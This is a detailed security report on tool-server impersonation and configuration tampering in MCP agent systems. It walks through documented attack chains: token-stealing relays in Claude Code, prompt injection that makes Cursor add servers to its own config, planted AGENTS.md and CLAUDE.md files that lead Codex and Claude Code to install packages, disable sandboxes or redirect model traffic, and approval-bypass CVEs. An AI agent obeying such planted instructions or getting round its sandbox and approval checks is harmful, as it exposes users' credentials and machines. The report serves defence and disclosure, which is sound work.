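# Server impersonation and configuration tampering in AI agent tool systems

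## How an agent finds and trusts a tool server

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model act through tools, which are functions for tasks such as looking up a record, reading a file or sending a message. Separate programs called tool servers usually provide these tools. The agent finds the servers through a configuration file that gives either a command to run or an address to contact for each one.

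In server impersonation, an attacker puts a false tool server in place of the genuine one. The attacker can do this through configuration tampering, which is an unauthorised change to the configuration file, or through a misleading listing in a public catalogue of servers. The false server can be a relay, which passes each call on to the genuine server and reads or alters it on the way, or an imitation server, which offers the same tools and answers the calls itself. In both cases the agent keeps working, so the user has little reason to check the server.

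Most of the evidence concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 and that many AI applications now use to reach external tools and data. Its versions are named by date, and the current one is 2026-07-28. On releasing that version, the project reported close to half a billion downloads a month for its main development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The protocol is plainly in wide use, though the figure is a loose measure because automated builds probably account for a good part of it.

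### From the configuration file to the answer

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) distinguishes three roles: host, client and server. The host is the application the user runs, such as a chat program or a code editor. It holds the conversation, enforces permissions and creates clients, each of which exchanges messages with exactly one server. The server offers the tools and can be a process on the user's own machine or a remote service. The language model has no role in the protocol. It receives text from the host and returns text, some of which the host turns into tool calls, so the model cannot independently tell which machine answered.

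Take a developer, Ana, whose coding agent uses two tool servers. One, "tickets", is the remote service of her company's support desk. The other, "notes", is a small program on her own computer that searches her notes and backs them up online. Her client configuration, the file that tells the client which servers to start or contact, holds two server entries:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "tickets": {
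      "type": "http",
      "url": "https://mcp.tickets.example/"
    },
    "notes": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": ["-y", "@example/notes-server"],
      "env": { "NOTES_BACKUP_KEY": "..." }
    }
  }
}
```

This layout is a convention among clients, not part of the protocol, and its details vary by application. The file's author chose the labels `tickets` and `notes`, which appear in menus and prompts but are not evidence of a server's identity. `type` sets how messages travel. `url` sets the address that receives the calls, and its host name is the entry's only information about the genuine ticket server.

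For the local server, `command` gives the program to run, here `npx`, which fetches and starts packages from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. Because the entry gives no full path, the operating system looks for `npx` in a list of directories and runs the first match. `args` holds the package name, which determines whose code runs, and `-y`, which lets npx install the package without asking. The entry names no version, so npx can install whatever release the registry currently offers. `env` passes settings and secrets to the program. When the official Python kit starts a server, it passes on only the environment variables that Model Context Protocol's *stdio* calls "safe to inherit". A key like Ana's therefore generally has to be set in `env`, where anyone who can read the file can read the key.

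Now Ana asks for the state of ticket 4182. By this time the host has read the file and created a client for each entry, and each client has fetched its server's tool definitions: the name, description and input schema of every tool. The host places these definitions before the model together with Ana's question. The model returns a request for the tool `get_ticket` with the number 4182. The host may ask Ana to confirm; then it hands the request to the tickets client, which looks up the host name from the entry, opens a connection and sends this:

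```http
POST / HTTP/1.1
Host: mcp.tickets.example
Mcp-Name: get_ticket
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Authorization: Bearer ACCESS-TOKEN
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Content-Type: application/json
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {
   "name": "get_ticket",
   "arguments": {"number": 4182},
   "_meta": {
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {},
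     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
       {"name": "coding-agent", "version": "3.1"},
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28"}}}
```

The server checks the access token, looks up the ticket and returns a result. The client passes the result to the host, which adds it to the model's text, and the model writes Ana's answer. The access token is the only credential in the request, and it identifies Ana to the server without giving her a way to check the server's identity.

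### Two transports, and no more sessions

MCP messages mean the same thing however they are sent, and Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) defines two standard ways to send them. "Notes" uses stdio (standard input and output), the text channels that an operating system gives every program. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) specifies that the client launches the server as a subprocess, writes one message per line to its input and reads the replies from its output. This uses no address or network connection. If the server process exits unexpectedly, the client should restart it, and whatever program the launch command then runs becomes the server.

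"Tickets" uses the HTTP transport, so the server runs independently of any client and can serve many of them at a single web address. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires each client message to be its own web request, and the server replies with either one JSON object or a stream of events that ends in the result. The tool's name appears in a header as well as in the body so that gateways and load balancers can route a call without reading the whole message. Machines between the client and the server are therefore a normal part of the design, and the client may be unable to tell a company's gateway from an attacker's relay.

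Older descriptions of MCP, including most of the security literature, include an `initialize` handshake, which a client had to complete first through the November 2025 revision. In the HTTP example that Model Context Protocol published with the May 2026 release candidate, the server answers the handshake with a session identifier that every later request must carry. The 2026-07-28 revision removed both the handshake and the session (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities, and any copy of a server can answer it. To get the server's details beforehand, a client can send an optional `server/discover` request.

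Removing the handshake matters less for impersonation than the size of the change suggests, because the handshake exchanged versions, capabilities and names but never proved who was at the other end. A stolen session identifier is now useless to an attacker on servers that support only the new revision. But the protocol no longer has a concept of "the same server as last time", so a client that wants that continuity has to establish it another way, such as by the address or a stored key. Older servers will also remain in use for a while. On stdio, a client that supports both generations sends `server/discover` first and falls back to the handshake if it gets an unfamiliar error or no reply, so a false server can choose the older rules.

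### Where the entries live and what an approval records

Clients commonly read two kinds of configuration file. A project-level file is stored in the project's directory, so everyone who works on the code gets it with the shared repository. A user-level file is stored in the user's home directory and applies to all of that person's projects. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads `.mcp.json` at the root of a project and keeps user-level entries in `~/.claude.json`. The code editor Cursor reads `.cursor/mcp.json` in the project and `~/.cursor/mcp.json` in the home directory. Ana's team would keep the tickets entry in the project file, because everyone needs it, and Ana would keep the notes entry in her user-level file.

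A project file lets one person's edit start programs on another person's machine, so some hosts ask before they use a server entry from one. The prompt shows all or part of the entry. If Ana accepts, the host stores her decision on her side, outside the repository, and does not ask again. The record includes at least the fact that she accepted an entry of that name. Whether it also includes the command, arguments or URL depends on the client, and this affects whether the host can detect a later edit to the entry. The record is not evidence about the server itself, because Ana approved text in a file before any server had run or answered.

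Users approve individual tool calls in a separate prompt. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of MCP's risks, describes human approval of tool calls as the primary and often the only defence against the dangers of agents. It is a weak defence against impersonation because the dialog shows the requested action, such as "get ticket 4182", and that text is the same whether the server is genuine or false.

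### What the protocol authenticates

The rest of this report uses some terms from cryptography and web security. A hash is a short value computed from data of any length. If the data change, so does the hash, and in practice nobody can construct two inputs with the same hash. A digital signature is a value that the holder of a private key computes over some data. Anyone with the matching public key can use it to check that the holder signed exactly those data. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a certain name, which on the web is usually a host name. It is signed by a certificate authority, an organisation that browsers and operating systems trust to issue certificates. TLS (Transport Layer Security) is the protocol that protects `https` connections. The server presents its certificate and proves that it holds the private key, after which both sides encrypt their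 traffic and can detect changes to it. A bearer token, such as the access token in Ana's request, is a credential that works for anyone who holds it.

Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *MCP-38*, sorted threats to MCP systems into 38 categories, drawing on the specification, existing threat lists, and published incidents and demonstrations. On identity, they write, "Trust is established purely by server URL or local path." They wrote in March 2026, when the protocol still had sessions, so the claim needs checking against the July text.

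A server reports its own name and version, but an imitation server can copy them. Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026) warns that the protocol does not verify this information and that clients should not rely on it for security decisions. Authorization, the procedure by which a client obtains and presents an access token, shows the server that the caller has permission rather than showing the client that the server is genuine. It is also optional. Jaiswal's *MCP 2026-07-28* (2026), a preview from the week before the release, listed standard web authorization as a requirement of the new version but cautioned readers to check the final text. That text, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), says implementations may still leave it out and local servers should take their credentials from the environment instead. The revision tightens the authorization rules for clients that use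 them, but its list of changes includes no server key and no signature or hash for tool definitions.

Shen and colleagues' word "purely" is too strong, at least for remote servers. When the tickets client connects to an `https` URL, TLS checks that the machine at the other end holds a valid certificate for `mcp.tickets.example`, and the connection fails if it doesn't. That protection comes from the web, not from MCP, and it depends on the entry saying `https`. In its security rules for authorization, Model Context Protocol (2026) explicitly requires HTTPS for the endpoints of the authorization server, which issues tokens. The list there doesn't mention the tool server's own address, but the OAuth standard on which those rules build requires protected transport wherever a token travels. The "notes" entry has no comparable check, and the sentence from March is literally true of it, because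 the program that starts is the server.

| Question | "tickets", over https | "notes", over stdio |
|---|---|---|
| Does the server match the entry? | TLS checks the certificate against the host name | No check |
| Does the entry point to the right server? | No check | No check |
| Is the server's reported name true? | No check | No check |
| May this user call the server? | Bearer token, if the server uses authorization | Credentials from the environment, if the program needs any |
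| Have the tool definitions changed since approval? | No check in the protocol | No check in the protocol |

Two of the network threats in Shen and colleagues' taxonomy need correction. In the first, an attacker takes over a DNS server, which translates host names into network addresses, and points a trusted name at his own machine, and the agent connects to it. Over `https` the connection should fail because the machine lacks a valid certificate for that name, unless the attacker's control of the name also let him obtain one. This does happen, since authorities commonly issue certificates to whoever can show control of the domain. The second threat is DNS rebinding, which they describe as a way to lead a client to a hostile server. The transport rules of the Model Context Protocol use the term for a different danger, in which a hostile website uses the visitor's browser to reach a tool server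 on the visitor's own machine. The rules require servers to check where such requests originate, which protects the server but not a client that has connected to the wrong one.

### Four attacker positions

How an attacker gets a false server accepted depends on what he can access. Gaire and colleagues list malicious developers, supply-chain attackers and insiders, but sorting attackers by their access is more useful for judging a defence, since an insider may later gain control of a package.

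An attacker with write access to a shared repository, such as a colleague, a contractor, or someone who has taken over either's account, can change the project-level file. If he edits the URL of the tickets entry, calls from everyone who pulls the change can go to his server. This access doesn't let him read Ana's home directory or her tokens. His edit also has to get past code review and, if her client asks again, the approval prompt, and it leaves a trace in the repository's history.

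A same-user process is a program running under Ana's own account, perhaps a malicious editor extension or the install script of an unrelated package. Ordinary file permissions do not protect one program's files from another program run by the same user. Such a process can read both configuration files, copy the backup key from the notes entry, change either entry and, if the host keeps approvals in an ordinary file, write a matching approval. Shen and colleagues list environment variables, configuration files and program memory among the places from which attackers take credentials. This is the hardest of the four positions to defend against, because the attacker may also have access to any hash or key that the client stores for later comparison.

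An attacker who controls a published package or a registry listing needs no prior access to Ana's machine. Her notes entry can stay the same while the code behind the package name changes, because npx fetches whatever the registry serves. Gaire and colleagues describe this kind of attacker as one who distributes tampered installers or quiet updates. A false listing deceives the person choosing a server. In a scenario from Shen and colleagues, an attacker registers a server as "github-mcp-server" in a catalogue that does not check who is registering, and the false server logs every tool call and takes repository tokens. If the listing gives a remote address, the TLS check succeeds because the attacker has a valid certificate for his own domain. Once npx starts a malicious package, the package runs as a same-user process and can rewrite the tickets entry too.

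An attacker who is on the same wireless network as Ana, or who controls a router or a DNS server, can get between her and "tickets". If the entry uses `http`, he can read and alter everything, including the token. If it uses `https`, he needs a certificate that her machine accepts. Ordinary certificate checks therefore stop most people in this position, and Shen and colleagues overstate the case when they blame interception in general on the lack of mandatory certificate pinning, a check against one particular stored certificate or key. Their source for the threat is a general list of web API risks, with no incident involving MCP. Pinning helps against someone who has an acceptable certificate. For instance, many companies run a proxy that inspects encrypted traffic, and install its certificate authority on every employee's machine. Whoever controls that proxy can read Ana's calls to "tickets"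 and copy her token. Her calls to "notes" never cross the network, but the package download does.

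## How an edited configuration redirects tool calls

An attacker who can edit Ana's tickets entry can make her client connect to his server by changing the host name in the `url` field. He doesn't need to break the encryption between her computer and `mcp.tickets.example`. If the new address is on a domain he owns, the TLS check still succeeds. If it is on Ana's own computer and starts with `http`, the client doesn't check a certificate. What Ana and the ticket company notice depends on whether the false server is a relay or an imitation server.

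### Relay and imitation server

Suppose Ana asks again for the state of ticket 4182. A relay opens its own `https` connection to the genuine ticket server and forwards her client's request, including the access token. The genuine server accepts the token and returns the ticket, which the relay passes back to Ana's client. An imitation server receives the number 4182 and returns text that the attacker's program made up, because the attacker doesn't know what the ticket says.

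| | Relay | Imitation server |
|---|---|---|
| Ana sees | The usual tool name and approval dialog, and a correct answer unless the relay alters it | The usual tool name and approval dialog, and an answer that she could find to be wrong |
| The model receives | The genuine tool definitions and results, or altered versions of them | Copied tool definitions and invented results |
| The ticket company sees | A normal call with Ana's valid token | No tool call |
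| The attacker gets | The token, the arguments and the results | The arguments, and the token if the client sends one |

The difference is clearest when a call is supposed to change something. If Ana has her agent reply to a customer, a relay delivers the reply, perhaps with a different bank account number in it. An imitation server reports that it sent the reply, but the customer gets nothing and eventually complains. An imitation server is therefore better suited to a short attack, or to one where the attacker mainly wants the data the agent sends, such as source code or customer records. It can also become a relay later, once it has a token to fetch real tickets.

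A false server may get a token, depending on the client and the entry. If the entry contains a fixed token, the client sends it to whatever address the entry gives. If Ana obtained her token by signing in, the client may use it only with the old address and ask her to sign in again. A false server of either kind can point the client to the ticket company's real sign-in page. The new token then goes to the false server unless the client or the company detects the wrong address.

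A relay can also sit between the client and a local server, with no network involved. The attacker changes the `command` in the notes entry to start his own program. That program starts the genuine notes package and copies each line between the package and the client. It also receives Ana's backup key from the entry's `env` field.

### Mitiga's relay in Claude Code

The security company Mitiga published the most detailed public account of such a relay, *Stealing MCP Tokens in Claude Code*, on 7 May 2026. Its researchers redirected Claude Code's connection to the tool server of Atlassian, whose products Jira and Confluence hold many companies' work tickets and internal documents. The user had connected that server through OAuth, the web's usual way to give an application limited access to an account. In OAuth, the user approves a list of permissions on the provider's page, and the application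 receives a bearer token.

The whole chain depends on `~/.claude.json`, Claude Code's user-level file. According to Mitiga, it holds the server entries, the record of which project folders the user trusts, and the OAuth tokens in plain text. A same-user process can therefore change addresses and approvals in one place. The chain also uses hooks, which are commands that a program runs automatically at a set moment, such as the end of an installation or the start of a session. It proceeds as follows:

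1. The developer installs an npm package that looks like a small utility. Its install script works out where developers usually keep their copies of repositories and marks those folders as trusted in `~/.claude.json`. When the developer later opens one of them, Claude Code finds the approval already in place and doesn't ask.
2. The developer copies a repository into one of the marked folders and opens it. The repository contains a hook for the start of a session, and Claude Code runs it because the folder counts as trusted.
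3. The hook's command edits `~/.claude.json` again and replaces the URL of the Atlassian server with a localhost address, meaning one on the developer's own machine, where the attacker's relay is listening.
4. The next time Claude Code opens or renews its connection to the server, it reads the new URL and connects to the relay. The OAuth token passes through the relay in the header of each request, and the integration keeps working.
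5. The hook runs at every later start. If the developer has corrected the URL in the meantime, the hook changes it back.

None of these steps needs a software bug or administrator rights. Each is a file operation that the operating system and Claude Code permit.

Mitiga says an attacker needs only one successful npm install on a machine that has a suitable server configured. This omits the second step's requirement that someone open a project containing the hook. In practice this is a small obstacle, because the install script runs with the developer's permissions and could place the hook in an existing project.

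If the tokens are in `~/.claude.json` in plain text, the install script can copy them without a relay, as SecurityWeek's *Claude Code OAuth Tokens Can Be Stolen Through Stealthy MCP Hijacking* points out. Mitiga says the relay provides persistence, because an ordinary malicious package takes what it can reach during installation and then stops, while this one keeps receiving new tokens. But that advantage comes mostly from the hook, which could instead copy the file again at every start. The relay adds access to the traffic, which lets the attacker read every ticket and document the agent fetches, and alter what the model receives or what the agent writes.

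In Mitiga's demonstration, the captured token gave access to Jira and Confluence, within the permissions the user had granted. To access other services, an attacker has to redirect those services' entries too, or copy their tokens from the file. SecurityWeek also calls a stolen token a master key to every tool connected to Claude Code, which is a broader claim than the demonstration supports.

Mitiga reported the chain to Anthropic on 10 April 2026, and Anthropic ruled it out of scope two days later. The researchers demonstrated the chain on their own accounts, and neither Mitiga nor SecurityWeek reports a victim.

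### What the provider logs, and what a new token changes

A provider's log typically records which account made a request, which network address it came from, and what it did. With a relay on localhost, all of this looks normal. The account is Ana's, and the token is valid because the ticket company issued it to her. The network address is also the usual one, because the relay runs on the same computer as her client.

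Mitiga makes a stronger claim about the address. Besides watching the traffic, its researchers gave the captured token to Claude and had it query Jira. The Atlassian log showed a real user, a valid session and an address that belongs to Anthropic. Mitiga considers this exactly what legitimate activity looks like at a company that uses Claude Code. The evidence is the proxy settings inside a Claude session and a log entry whose address the researchers looked up. It shows that a sandboxed Claude session can send requests through Anthropic's network and that an attacker can hide there, but not that every copy of Claude Code on a laptop reaches its tool servers by that route. If a company's agents normally call from the office network, a request from Anthropic's address could stand out.

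The only remaining clue is the content of the requests, which is weak evidence. Mitiga's example is a search for tickets that mention credentials, a search that a developer might run several times a week.

If Ana suspects a theft and revokes her token at the ticket company, the attacker's copy stops working immediately. Her client's next call also fails, so the client obtains a new token, either by having Ana sign in again or by using a refresh token, a longer-lived credential kept for this purpose. The client then sends the new token to the address in the tickets entry. If that is still the relay's address, the attacker gets the new token as soon as Ana makes her next call, and he can use it as he used the old one unless it only works together with a key he lacks.

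Correcting the URL before revoking the token doesn't help either while the hook remains, because the hook restores the relay the next time Claude Code starts. Ana has to remove the hook before she repairs the entry and replaces the token. Someone who follows the standard advice to replace a leaked credential quickly will do these steps in the wrong order.

### CurXecute: the agent edits its own configuration

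Mitiga's chain needs a malicious program on the developer's machine. But a coding agent routinely edits files, and its configuration is a file, so an attacker can use prompt injection to make the agent change it. In a prompt injection, the model follows instructions that an attacker has placed in text it reads for some other task. The attacker needs none of the four kinds of access described earlier, only a way to get text in front of the model. Ana's ticket server provides one even if the server is genuine, because anyone can write to a support desk.

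Abu (2025) showed this in Cursor in *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells*. He worked at Aim Labs, the research group of a security company, and named the flaw CurXecute. It arose because Cursor saved the agent's suggested changes to `mcp.json` to disk while the user was still deciding whether to accept them, and immediately started any new server added to that file.

In Abu's demonstration, the user has connected Cursor to a tool server for the chat service Slack, and the attacker posts a message in a public channel. When the user asks for a summary of his messages, Cursor fetches the attacker's message along with the others, and its text leads the model to "improve" `mcp.json` by adding a server entry. Cursor saves the entry and runs its command before the user can reject the suggestion. Abu chose a harmless command that creates an empty file.

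Published descriptions of the flaw, CVE-2025-54135, disagree about which file was involved and which version fixed it. Abu describes the user-level file in the home directory and says that version 1.3 fixed the problem. The CVE record, as GCVE (2025) reproduces it, describes the project-level file. It says that Cursor asked for approval before the agent edited an existing file of this type, but not before it created a new one. On that description, a project that already had an `mcp.json` was better protected than one without. The record and Tenable's *CVE-2025-54135, CVE-2025-54136* both give 1.3.9 as the fixed version, so 1.3.9 is the safer minimum. Cursor's advisory, which SecurityWeek quotes, confirms that the agent could write sensitive MCP files and so cause an attacker's code to run as a new server.

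CurXecute appears not to have been used in real attacks. Tenable says nobody exploited it before a fix existed, reasoning that the researchers had reported it privately. Abu reported it on 7 July 2025, Cursor's developers merged a fix the next day, and he published on 1 August. But someone else could have found the flaw even though Aim Labs kept it private. The catalogue record is slightly better evidence because it listed exploitation as "none" on 5 August.

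Abu's entry started a command and did not redirect an existing server. But a command that Cursor starts runs under Ana's user account, so it has the same access to her files that Mitiga's install script had and could change the URL of her tickets entry in the same way.

### The planted file in the Downloads folder

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, which Gal Weizman and Omer Samet published on 22 October 2026, describes an instruction file aimed at a coding agent that turned up that month on a customer's computer. Forever sells monitoring for AI agents, and its software had stopped a coding agent from installing `function-color`, a known malicious npm package. The researchers traced the instruction to install it to an `AGENTS.md` file in the customer's Downloads folder. Developers put these files in a project to tell agents how to work on it, and Codex, OpenAI's coding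 agent, reads them before it starts a task. This one looked like ordinary engineering notes, and nobody knew how it had got there.

The researchers then reproduced the attack and extended it to Claude Code. Press accounts have tended to merge the incident with these later tests. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, for example, reports that the file on the customer's machine also stole session tokens, but the file that steals tokens is a different one, written by Weizman and Samet.

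| Event | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An agent follows a planted `AGENTS.md` and tries to install `function-color` | A customer's machine | Forever blocks the install before any code runs |
| A web page saves an instruction file to the Downloads folder without a click | Forever's demonstration page | It works, with differences between browsers |
| Codex follows the attacker's original file | Isolated virtual machine | Codex runs the planted package in more than 90% of attempts |
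| Claude Code follows a file that the researchers wrote | Forever's tests | Claude Code redirects its model traffic in about half of attempts |
| The same file leads to code running within the same session | Forever's tests | About a fifth of attempts |

The researchers plausibly suggest that such a file could arrive through a web page. David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, reports that the news site BleepingComputer tried the demonstration page and received a harmless file. Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved it without asking, though they showed a download notification, and Brave asked first. It is unknown whether the customer's file came from a web page.

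The harm the package would have done there is also uncertain. David writes that the campaign behind `function-color` delivers malware to Windows systems, but the planted file starts the installation through a macOS job launcher.

Forever reports that about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder. Its customers are companies, and a company may count if one employee did this once, so the figure is weak evidence of how common the habit is among developers.

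### What Codex added to its settings

According to David, the attacker's file also contained instructions for Codex to add an entry for a server called "project tools" to `~/.codex/config.toml`, the user-level file for Codex's settings. The entry's command used the macOS job launcher to install the package, which, according to Forever, kept the installation outside Codex's control. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* and Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026) also describe the new entry and report that Codex added it before starting the user's task. Because the configuration file applies to the whole machine, every later Codex session loads the attacker's server, whatever folder the user opens.

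The accounts agree about the server entry, but they don't confirm it independently because they all draw on the same tests by Forever. The entry they describe is from the virtual machine. On the customer's computer, Forever's software intervened during the installation.

"Project tools" is meant to rerun the attacker's command at each start, much as the hook does in Mitiga's chain. It doesn't impersonate an existing server. An attacker who can get an agent to add an entry could presumably also get it to change the URL of an existing one, but Abu and Forever demonstrated only the addition.

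Several conditions qualify the rate of more than 90%, and Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* describes most of them. In most tests the researchers replaced the malicious package with a harmless one that opens a calculator, and they ran the real package once. Codex follows an `AGENTS.md` only in a folder it trusts, and it trusts the Downloads folder only after the user has worked there. The planted document is about 13 kilobytes long, and the researchers believe that its length and dull tone help the attack, because Codex refuses a short request to install the package.

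Neither Help Net Security nor Mynavi News gives the number of attempts, so the percentage is hard to interpret. Ten successes in eleven attempts would be more than 90%, but would also be statistically compatible with a true rate below 60%. If more than 90% of a hundred attempts succeeded, the true rate would very probably be above 80%. The tests show that the attack works and doesn't depend on rare luck, but they don't support a precise comparison between Codex and Claude Code, especially since the two agents received files with different instructions.

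Codex's permission settings also matter. According to OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, commands in a project under version control can by default write within the project but not to its `.codex` folder, and they have no network access. A command should therefore need extra permission to change the settings file in the home directory or to download a package. David reports that the planted file contained a way around these limits, an instruction for Codex to start a second Codex session with the approval prompts and the sandbox switched off. Help Net Security doesn't report which permissions the first session had or whether anyone approved its actions, so the rate may be lower on installations that keep the defaults.

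### Redirecting the model instead of a tool

According to Weizman and Samet, Claude Code was much harder to fool, and the attack that worked on it had a different target. Their `CLAUDE.md` file is written to look like a company's instructions for using an internal gateway. It contains an instruction to save one value in the project's settings, `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, which is the address where Claude Code sends its requests to the language model. Companies have a legitimate reason to set this value, which is to route requests through their own gateways, according to Backslash Security (2026), which described the same weakness in August. Claude Code sends its requests to whatever address the setting contains, with the user's sign-in token attached and without a warning.

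Claude Code made this change in about half of the attempts, though reports differ on what the figure measures. Clubic describes it as how often the agent completed the whole chain, and Mynavi News as how often it processed remote code. Help Net Security, quoting the researchers, gives it as the rate of redirection and reports a lower rate, about a fifth, for code that ran within the same session. For code to run within the same session, the file had to get Claude Code to start a helper agent, which connected through the attacker's server right away. Otherwise the attacker had to wait until the user next started Claude Code in the same folder.

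In this attack, the false server replaces the model provider, while every tool server remains genuine. For Ana, this would be worse than a relay in front of "tickets". Her host sends the model the whole conversation, including the results of earlier tool calls, so the attacker would read her tickets and notes without changing either server entry. His server could also answer in the model's place and request tool calls. In the tests, it had Claude Code run commands with the sandbox off. Separately, the researchers presented a captured sign-in token to Anthropic's real service, which treated them as the victim.

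An attacker doesn't always need to persuade an agent to make such a change. In February, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) reported in *Caught in the Hook* that a malicious repository could include its own settings files for Claude Code. An attacker could use hooks, server entries and environment variables in those files to run commands and steal Anthropic API keys when a developer copied the repository and opened it. These were again laboratory findings, and the two researchers, who work at the security company Check Point, disclosed them to Anthropic before publishing.

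## Protecting the configuration and the approvals tied to it

Suppose Ana approves a shared server entry named `tickets`, and her client records the approval by name only. Anyone who can edit the project file can later change the entry's address or command without triggering another approval prompt.

### MCPoison

Cursor had this weakness until July 2025. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, named it MCPoison and showed how someone with write access to a shared repository could exploit it. The attacker first adds a server entry with a harmless command, such as one that prints a word. A colleague opens the project and accepts Cursor's prompt. The attacker then replaces the command but keeps the entry's name. Cursor runs the new command when the colleague next updates the project, and again every time the colleague opens it. In the researchers' test, the new command gave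 them remote control of the machine.

A careful colleague is no safer than a careless one here, because the entry really is harmless when the prompt appears.

The official record, MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), rates the flaw 7.2 out of 10. It also covers a second route, in which an attacker who can write files on the victim's machine edits the entry there. The US cybersecurity agency CISA noted no exploitation when it assessed the flaw on 4 August 2025.

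Charikov and colleagues at Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July, and Cursor's developers released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes didn't mention the flaw, so the researchers tested the new version and found that it asks for approval again after any change to an entry, even an added space.

### Claude Code and the trusted folder

In *MCP Config Swap*, Belt reports the same behaviour in Claude Code versions 2.1.34 and 2.1.63. The client kept a plain list of approved server names in `.claude/settings.local.json`, a personal settings file inside the project folder. Belt approved an entry called "helper", pointed it at a different script, and restarted Claude Code. The new script ran without a prompt. Users who had chosen to approve all of a project's servers were more exposed, because that choice also covered any entries an attacker added later.

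Anthropic closed Belt's report without a fix, reasoning that someone who can change a project's `.mcp.json` already has considerable trust in that project. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* describes similar replies. In February 2026, Mindgard told Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI kept trusting a project after its configuration had changed. All three companies closed the reports as intended behaviour or as information only.

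The attacker has even less to do in the case Kev Breen describes in Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (2026). Breen imagines the maintainer of a public project who trusted the project's folder months ago. A stranger opens a pull request, a proposed change on a separate branch of the code, and the maintainer switches to that branch to review it. The branch contains a new `.mcp.json` with an entry that is named "playwright", after a popular tool for testing web pages, but contains the attacker's command. When the maintainer opens Claude Code, the command runs before he types anything, even if he hasn't signed in.

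MCPoison works only if the attacker can write to the shared repository and the user has already approved an entry with the same name. Breen's attacker needs neither, because anyone can open a pull request against a public project, and the user's earlier approval of the folder covers the new entry.

Anthropic told Breen that Claude Code was working as designed. It said that trusting a folder covers the configuration in it and whatever the user later checks out there, "including other branches". The trust prompt is therefore not meant to stop a malicious pull request against a trusted repository. Anthropic added that VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, treats trusted folders the same way.

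The comparison with VS Code is only partly right. Trust in a VS Code folder does survive a change of branch, but according to the VS Code documentation that Mindgard quotes, the user must also confirm a tool server after its configuration changes. This confirmation is close to what Breen wants.

According to Anthropic's November 2026 documentation, Claude Code shows a second prompt in interactive sessions before it uses a server from `.mcp.json`. Breen did not see this prompt, perhaps because the documentation describes a later version or because he had already approved all of the project's servers. Anthropic did not dispute in its reply that the command ran.

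OpenAI gave Mindgard a more practical reason for not asking again, which is that people who see too many prompts stop reading them. Mindgard answers that server entries rarely change once a project is running, so most users would see no prompt in an ordinary week. Mindgard offers no measurements, but this is plausible. The argument is weaker for everything else Mindgard wants to cover, including hooks and slash commands, because teams may edit those more often. Prompting only when a change affects what the client starts or contacts would keep the number of prompts low.

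### CVE-2026-47751: the same file on a build machine

Anthropic did fix a closely related problem in the Claude Code Action, which runs Claude Code inside GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs. For example, when a maintainer writes a comment asking Claude to review a pull request, GitHub starts a temporary machine, called a runner, which often holds passwords and keys for the job.

GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q* (2026) attributes the flaw to a combination of three choices: the action checked out the pull request's branch, read `.mcp.json` from it, and enabled every server listed. An attacker only had to open a pull request with a malicious entry in that file and wait for an authorised person, or an automatic rule, to start the action. The command in that entry then ran on the runner and could steal the job's secrets.

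According to Tenable's *Anthropic Claude Code Action Runner Arbitrary Code Execution via Malicious MCP Server* (2026), Tenable reported the vulnerability to Anthropic on 12 February 2026. The next day, the report was dismissed as a configuration issue in an initial check, Tenable objected, and Anthropic reopened it with low severity. Anthropic raised the severity to medium on 22 February and confirmed a fix on 24 March. Tenable lists 1.0.78 as the fixed version, while the GitHub advisory and NVD's *CVE-2026-47751 Detail* (2026) list 1.0.74, so 1.0.78 or later is the safer choice for anyone who pins the action to a specific version.

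In the fix that OSV's *CVE-2026-47751* (2026) describes, the action now restores `.mcp.json` and the `.claude` folder from the base branch, the project's own branch that the pull request would change. Claude can still read the stranger's code, but its configuration comes from people who can already change the project. The fix doesn't rely on a prompt because nobody would be there to answer it. A client on a laptop could do the same when its user opens a stranger's branch, which would stop Breen's attack without asking the user anything.

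Anthropic treats the two cases differently based on consent. Breen's maintainer had accepted the folder, but nobody had done so on the runner. In both cases, the attacker opens a pull request.

In other automated runs, Claude Code still loads a project's servers without asking. Anthropic documents this behavior for runs that a script starts with the `-p` option or through the Agent SDK, its kit for building agents. The `--strict-mcp-config` option limits such a run to the servers specified in the script. If Ana's company runs an agent every night, it should use that option or have the job stop when a configuration entry has changed.

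### An approval that covers the whole entry

Belt, Breen and Mindgard all propose storing a hash of the approved configuration and checking the current configuration against it at each start. Ana's "notes" entry shows how this works.

The client first writes the entry in a canonical form, one fixed way of writing the same data, so that equal entries always produce equal text. Here the fields go in alphabetical order, optional spaces disappear, and a missing field becomes `null`. The arguments keep their order, because a command can behave differently if they swap places. The result is one line:

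```json
{"args":["-y","@example/notes-server"],"command":"npx","env":{"NOTES_BACKUP_KEY":"..."},"url":null}
```

A few lines of Python can produce this text and its hash:

```python
import hashlib, json

def entry_hash(entry):
    fields = {k: entry.get(k) for k in ("command", "args", "env", "url")}
    text = json.dumps(fields, sort_keys=True, separators=(",", ":"))
    return hashlib.sha256(text.encode("utf-8")).hexdigest()
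```

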